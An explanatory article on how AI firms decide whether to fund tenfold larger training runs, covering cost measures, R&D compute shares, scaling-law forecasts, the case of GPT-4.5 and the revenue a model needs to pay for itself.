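# How firms decide whether to pay for AI training runs ten times larger

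## What does a firm buy when it pays for a training run ten times larger?

A modern AI model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers. For weeks or months, computers feed text into the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model for customers is called inference. A firm pays to train each model once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses it.

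Training a model and answering users both consume compute, the amount of calculation, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each operation is a single sum that a pocket calculator could do. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one such sum per second, this would take about 400 million years. Answering one user takes roughly 100 trillion operations, so a training run uses about as much compute as a trillion answers. The calculations run on specialised chips called GPUs, and one of these, Nvidia's H100, has become the usual unit for comparing data centres.

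Training costs grow so fast that people in the field talk about them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train in 2020, and the most expensive runs of 2025 cost hundreds of millions. From here on, a "step" means a tenfold increase in spending on the largest training run. A firm has to decide on each step before the better model exists, so it has to predict whether the model will earn enough to justify the cost.

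### Deciding one step at a time

In June 2023 Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an argument for expecting training runs to keep growing tenfold. He was answering a sceptical question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Patel said that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had cost something like $50 million or $100 million, and that four or five more orders of magnitude would take trillions of dollars, as much as the entire economies of large countries. He asked how anyone could sustain that.

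Shulman pointed out that chips and training methods were improving while budgets grew. He cited estimates that hardware efficiency doubled about every two years, the efficiency of training methods in less than a year, and budgets about every six months. A model with a thousand times GPT-4's effective compute would therefore need much less than a thousand times its budget. He still agreed that spending 10,000 times what GPT-4 cost would take about a trillion dollars.

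He then broke the decision into steps. A firm decides only on the next step, weighing how risky and uncertain the result is against how much revenue growth it could bring, so nobody in 2023 had to approve a trillion-dollar run. If the potential growth justifies the risk, the firm pays, sees what the new model can do, and decides on the following step with more information and perhaps more income.

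At the low end of the possible returns, he had heard talk at Google and Microsoft that shifting one percentage point of the search market was worth a billion dollars, which "can fund a lot". At the high end is the world economy of about $100 trillion a year, of which workers receive between $50 trillion and $70 trillion in wages. He said a system able to do all that work would justify devoting the whole economy to building it, provided it did not end in catastrophe. Between these extremes, the decision at each step depends on how the revenue compares with the risk.

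Shulman was nearly certain that a billion-dollar run would happen. He said it was "absolutely going to happen", since large technology companies already had R&D budgets of tens of billions. He thought the steps could go on to $100 billion if each larger model performed substantially better and opened new uses, and most of the argument rests on that condition. He had in mind self-driving cars that finally work, or models that replace software engineers in bulk or make them far more productive, rather than a somewhat better search engine.

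He also checked whether the world could make enough chips. Nvidia then had revenue of about $25 billion a year, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, had over $50 billion. Nvidia had accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and much of that was for video games. He thought firms could reach a $10 billion run by switching existing factories to AI chips and using the chips already in their own clouds, and that better chips would raise this to $100 billion. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories, which take years to build, although a firm earning very high revenue from AI could pay to have them built faster.

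Shulman also described a world in which firms raise spending to $100 billion and find that software progress has slowed and their models still cannot do enough skilled work. By then they would have used up the one-time gain from moving money, factories and scientists into AI from the rest of the economy. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. This is why he put so much of his probability for very advanced AI in the ten years after 2023.

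Patel describes how each training run could pay for a larger one. If GPT-4 costs $100 million and brings in $500 million, OpenAI recovers its $100 million and has $400 million for the next run. The next model brings in $4 billion, which funds the run after that. This arithmetic is appealing but rather too simple. It leaves out salaries, the experiments that came before the run, and the cost of serving the customers who paid the $500 million. It also assumes that the cost of GPT-4 is a single number.

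### Three prices for the same run

A model's cost can mean the wear on the chips during its final training run, which produces the version the firm releases. It can also mean the purchase price of the whole cluster used for that run, or the cost of R&D compute, which is everything the firm spent on computation while developing models, including experiments and failures. Published figures mix these measures freely and can differ by a factor of ten or twenty for the same model.

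Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, worked out the wear, or amortised cost, for 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They charged each model for only part of its chips' price, because chips can be used again after a run but lose value as better ones arrive. They assumed that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which newer GPUs improved in performance per dollar, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year.

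The calculation has two stages. It first marks the chip down for its age when training starts:

start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Then it charges the run for the value lost while the run lasts:

amortised cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10) is the yearly rate of loss. The purchase price covers the chip, servers and networking, but not electricity.

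Leaked data put GPT-4's training run at about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Cottier's team estimated that the hardware cost $800 million. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, the formula marks them down to about $420 million. A run of 95 days takes up 26% of a year, and 0.26 × 0.32 × $420 million comes to $35 million. Adding electricity brings the total close to the $40 million that Cottier's team gives for GPT-4.

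So the same run cost $40 million amortised or $800 million at purchase price, and both figures are valid. The amortised cost is the right one for judging whether a model earned back what it used up. The purchase price shows how much capital a firm has to find before it can start, and how much it stands to lose if demand never comes. Across the models in the study, the purchase price was 10 to 100 times the amortised cost.

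A quicker way to price a final run is to multiply its chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly rate. Cottier's team also tried this and got figures about twice as high on average. They trust these figures less for individual models, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. The two methods give similar growth rates from 2016 to 2023, at 2.4 times a year with amortised costs and 2.5 times with cloud prices. At 2.4 times a year, a tenfold increase in cost takes about two years and seven months.

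The team also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and salaries, for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (counting their shares in the company), and energy only 2–6%.

The staff figure is the least certain of these. It comes from counting the contributors named on each model's paper (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini Ultra), guessing how much of their time each one gave, and applying typical pay. Gemini Ultra is at the top of the range partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply and lists its contributors generously. The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although amortised hardware costs over the whole of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. One might expect the share to shrink as runs grow, since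 ten times the chips hardly needs ten times the people. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the team warns against extrapolating from them. Their totals also leave out the data-centre buildings and whatever the developers paid for training data.

### A $500 million run on a $5 billion campus

By 2025 the sums had grown about tenfold again. A campus with 100,000 H100 chips costs roughly $5 billion to build, or $50,000 per chip including servers, networking, buildings and power supply. If a firm uses the whole campus for one run lasting about 104 days, the run takes 250 million chip-hours and costs $500 million at the going rental rate of about $2 per chip-hour.

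Real runs look much like this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. It reached the same median cost using rental prices as it did using depreciation plus electricity. But both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $400 million, while the low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion.

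A firm must find $5 billion to do $500 million worth of work because the run needs all the chips at once. Spreading it over a tenth of the campus would stretch 104 days to nearly three years, and by then rivals would have trained on better hardware. For the rest of the year, the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. At $2 an hour, the campus produces about $1.75 billion of chip time a year, and the run uses a little over a quarter of it. $500 million is an accurate price for the model as long as the firm has a use for the remaining chip time; otherwise, the firm has in effect paid $5 billion for the model.

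Firms with plenty of customers have the opposite problem, because chips used for training can't serve those customers. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI on a run of 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the compute in Ostrovsky's example. Such a run would have occupied around half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the time for three months. He thought that "would be pretty irresponsible", given that OpenAI needed them for inference and experiments. The full cost of the run would then include the revenue and research it displaced, which none of the estimates above include.

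A run ten times larger costs $5 billion and, if it lasts the same length of time, needs a $50 billion campus. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

A firm that spends ten times more on a training run usually gets more than ten times the compute, because chips improve in the time it takes to scale up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. At those rates, spending rises tenfold in about 22 months, and compute rises nearly twentyfold. Most of the difference comes from chips, whose performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. A firm that increases its spending tenfold today, using today's chips, gets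 only ten times the compute.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

The final training run comes at the end of a long search, in which researchers try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that the firm never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, against $1.8 billion on inference, based on figures that OpenAI showed investors and journalists then reported. The $5 billion is partly a guess, because the reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research compute spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

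In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each model the companies had released, then converted it into dollars by assuming how busy the chips were and what an hour on them cost.

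| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final training runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu had wondered whether firms behind the leaders would have a higher share, since they can copy what works without searching for it themselves. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The conclusion that final runs take a small part of the money looks much safer, because it holds both for OpenAI and for two firms that each spent less than a twentieth as much.

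The final run's share is smaller than Cottier's team had allowed for. They assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run at least a quarter of the total. The two figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for basic research and work on later models, whereas Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of one model at a time. But a firm has to pay for all of it. On OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a $500 million run comes with an R&D compute bill of about $5 billion. In Patel's loop, $500 million of revenue pays for a $100 million run and leaves $400 million over, but on these proportions the revenue would not cover the R&D compute.

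The price of the final training run can fall while a firm's total spending on R&D compute rises. OpenAI very probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for the later phase of training, in which a model practises reasoning through problems. Those methods could match the performance of a conventional model with roughly a tenth of the spending on the earlier phase. They also required many experiments, and OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

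The best model does not have to come from the most expensive run, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the leading models of early 2025, and Anthropic told Ethan Mollick in a note, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

### The steps firms have taken

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so almost all the available figures are estimates. Meyer (2024) collected the early ones in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, up to July 2026.

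| Training run | Date | Cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | over $4.6 million | Estimate by the cloud company Lambda, in Meyer |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $40 million | Estimate, amortised hardware and energy, by Cottier and colleagues |
| GPT-4, second figure | March 2023 | "more than" $100 million | Remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Meyer |
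| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | early 2025 | about $400 million | Estimate, from the middle of the ranges given by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $490 million | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Costliest run in the database | July 2026 | hundreds of millions, about ten times GPT-4 | Estimate, amortised, in 2023 dollars, from Poleg |

The cost of the largest final run rose about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or two tenfold steps in five years. Where the first step ended depends on which figure for GPT-4 is right. The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is a full step using Cottier's figure of $40 million, but only about two thirds of a step, on a logarithmic scale, using Altman's $100 million.

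The public estimates include no training run that cost $1 billion or more, though several people expected one by now. Meyer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Cottier's team extended their trend and projected that costs would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is about a doubling each year, which is slower than their trend.

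Some of that slowdown is probably real, because for a while firms found cheaper ways to improve a model than a bigger run, as GPT-5 illustrates. Some of it may come from missing data, because the database covers only models whose cost outsiders can estimate. Total spending has risen much faster than the cost of the record run. Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. At an annual rate, that is a rise of about ninetyfold, or almost two tenfold steps in three years, though it includes inference for a fast-growing number of customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, Epoch AI reports. If half of that went to R&D and a tenth of that half to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI's final runs for the year would cost $2.5 billion in total, enough for one run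 above $1 billion that no outsider has yet priced.

The machines for such a run exist. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using all of it for a hundred days would cost about $7 billion at $2 per H100-hour, or somewhat less in practice because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

Whether Shulman's billion-dollar run has happened therefore depends on which cost is counted. GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million to buy, and the next generation's clusters cost well over $1 billion. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute passed $1 billion in 2024 at the latest. Nobody has publicly shown that the amortised cost of a single final run has reached $1 billion.

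The $100 billion run is ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity matters more in this case. When Shulman tested that figure against the output of chip factories, he was thinking about hardware that firms would have to buy. The $100 billion "Stargate" project that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering in early 2024 was also a data centre. If a campus costs ten times as much as its final run, a $100 billion campus supports a run of about $10 billion, a little more than one tenfold step beyond Grok 4. A final run that itself cost $100 billion would need a $1 trillion campus.

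## How well can a firm predict what ten times more compute will achieve?

Before a firm pays for a large training run, its researchers train a series of much smaller models in the same way, measure how well each one does, and fit a curve to the results. They extend this curve, called a scaling law, to the size of run they are considering. It predicts the model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text it did not train on. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so a model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

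### From small runs to a large one

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the larger model the team built to test it:

L = E + a/n^α + b/d^β

L is the loss, n is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is never fully predictable. The term a/n^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and b/d^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants a and b set how large these losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and its data grow. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part a firm can pay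 to lower.

Training compute is roughly proportional to n × d. A firm with ten times the compute can therefore make both the model and its data √10, or about 3.16, times larger. If both exponents are 0.3, each term is multiplied by

(√10)^−0.3 = 10^−0.15 ≈ 0.71

Ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss. A second tenfold increase leaves about half of the original amount. Each increase costs ten times as much as the one before and removes less loss.

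In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a published chart. Their exponents were 0.35 and 0.37, compared with the original 0.34 and 0.28. With the new constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for the Chinchilla model (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would reduce the loss to 1.92, meaning the model would typically give the right token a probability of 14.6% instead of 13.9%. That gain looks tiny for ten times the money, and the formula doesn't measure what it would be worth.

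The original team's fitting program stopped too early and produced constants that implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The team's other two methods and the corrected fit all imply about 20. A firm that relied on the faulty constants would have built a model about half the ideal size for its compute and trained it on nearly twice the ideal amount of text.

Even the correct ratio of training tokens to parameters only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that firms often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run for customers.

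### How the forecasts have held up

The most famous test of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve with compute as the only variable to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast spanned four tenfold increases in compute. OpenAI made it shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and it was highly accurate. However, this is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and the forecast came after OpenAI had committed to the run.

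Independent tests cover smaller models. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports predicting the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7%, using 1/300 of the compute needed to train that model.

An error of 0.7% can matter because the improvement a firm is paying for is also small. The predicted improvement also depends on which curve the researchers fit, and two curves that agree about small models can differ fourfold at a larger scale. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out the irreducible loss find that total loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, or 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives about 10% for a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but less than 3% for a model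 the size of Chinchilla.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, August 2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on two large sets of training runs, one carried out by the team at Meta and one published by other researchers. Within the range of the runs used for fitting, the formula's average error in predicting loss was about 0.8%. For models well outside that range, the error was 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. The models with the 5.2% error used only about ten times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. At that size, a tenfold increase in compute should itself lower the loss by about 5%, so the error was as large as the expected gain.

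Videau's team got better results with a formula that lets model size and data interact, which takes one more exponent. This cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but barely improved the 2.5% one. At the scale of today's leading models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas differ by a factor of a hundred.

A firm planning a real run can usually do better than these tests suggest. The test sets include models that nobody would sell, such as tiny ones trained on enormous amounts of text, and the checks of long-range predictions used only three runs in one set and seven in the other. According to Videau and colleagues, leading developers mostly keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fit a curve to compute alone. That makes forecasting easier, but the forecast holds only for the recipe the firm has tested. The largest runs in the Meta study also used hundreds of times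 less compute than GPT-4, so they can't show how well the formulas work at the scale firms now pay for.

### From lower loss to useful work

Customers don't buy lower loss. They want working code or correct answers, and these are harder to forecast.

OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published its prediction for the third easiest, which was very accurate. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

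The GPT-4 Technical Report left the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems out of its performance predictions because smaller models almost never solved them. If a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a thousand attempts will probably produce no successes, which leaves researchers nothing to extrapolate from. This is a serious limitation for a firm deciding whether to pay for a larger run, since much of the value of a better model lies in work that earlier models couldn't do.

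Performance can also stay flat as compute grows and then rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, models begin to improve only once their loss falls below a certain threshold. Sometimes the trend reverses. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, but it did much better than all the earlier models.

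Such jumps happen partly because useful jobs often consist of many steps. If a job needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. A small improvement can therefore make an unusable product usable, but it can also have no visible effect if the model is still far too unreliable or was already good enough.

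### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a firm paying for ten times more compute and getting less than it wanted. OpenAI uses each whole number in the GPT series to mark a hundredfold increase in compute, so a half-number increase means tenfold. In a recorded discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes, the team's chief system architect said they were "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several.

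Outside estimates differ on whether the increase was tenfold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times its figure for GPT-4, but marks the estimate as low-precision. It seems to have inferred the number from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chips and the length of the run implies a larger increase. The middle of its ranges is about 185 million H100-hours. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a typical rate, the run used about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times as much as GPT-4.

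OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the new model with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
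| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual questions. But human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. A much smaller model easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and at fixing software.

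The price made this worse. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million tokens it generated, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. On launch day, OpenAI was already considering whether to keep offering the model to developers. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop, because the new GPT-4.1 had "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost, BGR reported. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens. Developers lost access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July, less than five months after its launch, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Paying ChatGPT users kept it until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

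None of this shows that the scaling law had failed. In the recorded discussion, a member of the GPT-4.5 team gave predictable loss as one of the two defining features of the GPT series. The other was that lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which is hard to budget for. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow measured how test scores rose with compute across Meta's eight Llama 3 models and extended the trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicted, or better. This is fairly good evidence that the larger run brought a normal improvement, although it assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI's lower estimate puts in doubt.

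Other methods had become much cheaper. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that making the first phase of training larger was not the best use of compute, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better on most problems. Competition mattered too. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and saw this as "a big disaster".

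OpenAI then focused on a smaller model, which became GPT-5. It could have added reasoning to GPT-4.5 instead, but experiments on such a large model would have been slower and more expensive, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute while rivals were catching up. The public therefore never saw what GPT-4.5 could do with full reasoning training. OpenAI had expected larger models and reasoning training to complement each other, so GPT-4.5's scores may understate the benefit of its extra compute.

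### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-4.5 got most of its ability from pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The reasoning models depend much more on reinforcement learning, which comes later. In this phase, the model attempts mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a firm can also improve their answers by using more compute for inference.

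When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning or for thinking about each question. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that longer reasoning had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and that larger initial training runs also continue to improve models.

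The new post-training methods were good value at first because firms had spent so little on post-training. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. To illustrate the tenfold saving behind GPT-5, Epoch AI uses round figures of $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. With the new methods, a firm could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The size of the saving is uncertain because the estimate rests on limited data and varies between tests.

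Scaling up reinforcement learning is inexpensive only while it is a small part of the training budget. If a firm spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on reinforcement learning, tripling the reinforcement learning budget adds only $4 million to a $202 million run. Once the firm spends $200 million on each, tripling it adds $400 million and doubles the total. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, firms could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would match it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that training runs would soon start growing again, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

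Reinforcement learning also gets less information from its compute than pre-training does. Every token of text in pre-training provides a training signal, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and be graded only on whether its final answer was right. The gains are also uneven. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and far worse at recalling facts, although its small size partly explains the weaker recall.

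The drawback of longer reasoning is that the firm pays for it with every answer. If each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by the same amount, the second improvement costs ten times as much as the first on every question. But the firm pays for this compute when customers ask questions, not years ahead, and it can charge them for it.

A firm that spends ten times more now has to divide the money between a larger model, more reinforcement learning and more inference. The long record of accurate loss forecasts covers only the larger model, so the overall result is harder to predict than before.

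### What a firm knows when it commits

A firm that has tested its recipe carefully can expect to predict its next model's loss to within perhaps 1%. It can also forecast average performance reasonably well on tasks that its smaller models sometimes manage, but this takes larger test runs. The 2024 study of over-trained models used a twentieth of the final compute to predict performance on tasks and a three-hundredth to predict loss. For a $500 million run, the task forecast would cost $25 million and the loss forecast less than $2 million.

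How long a training run will take is less certain. OpenAI did several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5, but the team still had to fix problems during the final run. At one stage, the estimated time to completion was about two years. One team member recalled that things looked bad about half the time but then turned out fine.

The supply of good text may also fall short. The GPT-4.5 team said that, for some kinds of data, it was now more limited by data than by compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size would leave 66% of the reducible loss if the model and its data grow together, and 71% if only the model grows. After a second tenfold increase, the figures would be 44% and 58%. A shortage of data does little harm at the first step and much more at the second, so a firm that looks only at its latest success could easily miss it.

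Scaling laws don't predict which new tasks a model will be able to do, what customers will pay for them, or how good the alternatives will be by the time the model is ready. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. OpenAI introduced o1 that September, five months before GPT-4.5 went on sale.

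## How much must the next model earn to pay for itself?

A firm can't know in advance what customers will pay for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can work out how much they would have to pay. The model pays for itself if

incremental revenue per year × gross margin × years in use ≥ development cost

Incremental revenue is what the firm earns with the new model beyond what it would earn without it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Banerjee and Wang (2026) formalize the rule in *The Reverse Big Push*, where a supplier trains a model when its margin per unit of usage, multiplied by the total usage it expects over the model's life, covers the training cost.

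If the gross margin is 60% and the firm replaces the model after 18 months, each dollar of yearly revenue contributes 0.6 × 1.5 = 90 cents towards the development cost. To pay for itself, a model that cost $1 billion needs about $1.1 billion of incremental revenue a year, one that cost $10 billion about $11 billion, and one that cost $100 billion about $111 billion.

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate, a $1 billion model would have to add about 3% to OpenAI's revenue and a $10 billion model 28%. A $100 billion model would have to bring in slightly more than $105 billion a year, the rate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached in August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

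These sums don't account for the wait between spending the money and earning it back. Banerjee and Wang's version discounts future usage for this reason. If the money comes back 15 months later on average and investors want a 10% annual return, the $10 billion model must earn about $12.5 billion a year instead of $11 billion.

### Changing the assumptions

The $10 billion case is very sensitive to what the firm counts as cost and how long the model lasts.

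| Assumptions for a $10 billion final run | Incremental revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| 60% margin, 18 months of use | $11 billion |
| Full R&D compute bill, at MiniMax's proportions | $49 billion |
| Full R&D compute bill, at OpenAI's 2024 proportions | $116 billion |
| Nine months of use | $22 billion |
| Four months of use | $50 billion |
| Price cut by half, same cost of serving | $33 billion |

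Including the full R&D compute bill makes the largest difference to how much the model must earn. By Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, a firm doing a $10 billion run would have a total R&D compute bill of $104 billion. Charging all of it to one model is harsh, but the firm's models must together cover it, along with the researchers' pay, which the table leaves out.

Cutting the price raises the revenue a model needs to pay for itself. At a 60% margin, a firm that charges $1 spends 40 cents on serving the customer and keeps 60 cents. If it halves the price, it keeps only 10 cents. It then needs $33 billion a year in revenue, which means selling six times as much at the lower price.

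Lower prices alone are unlikely to bring in that much extra usage. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many firms' models. It found that overall demand is inelastic, so usage rises proportionally less than prices fall, though it also found some evidence that very cheap, fast models attract many new uses. A firm that halves its serving cost along with its price keeps its 60% margin and needs only twice the usage.

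The 60% margin is optimistic for a firm with many free users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's gross margin at about 30% in late 2025, compared with 60% to 80% for typical software companies. Free users account for most of the gap. OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent roughly $4.5 billion on computation for paying customers, which would leave a margin of about 66%, but it spent around another $4 billion on free users.

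Sevilla and his colleagues also estimated whether GPT-5 had paid for itself. They credited it with all of OpenAI's revenue between its release in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 that December, about $6 billion. Inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that, but it was OpenAI's leading model for only four.

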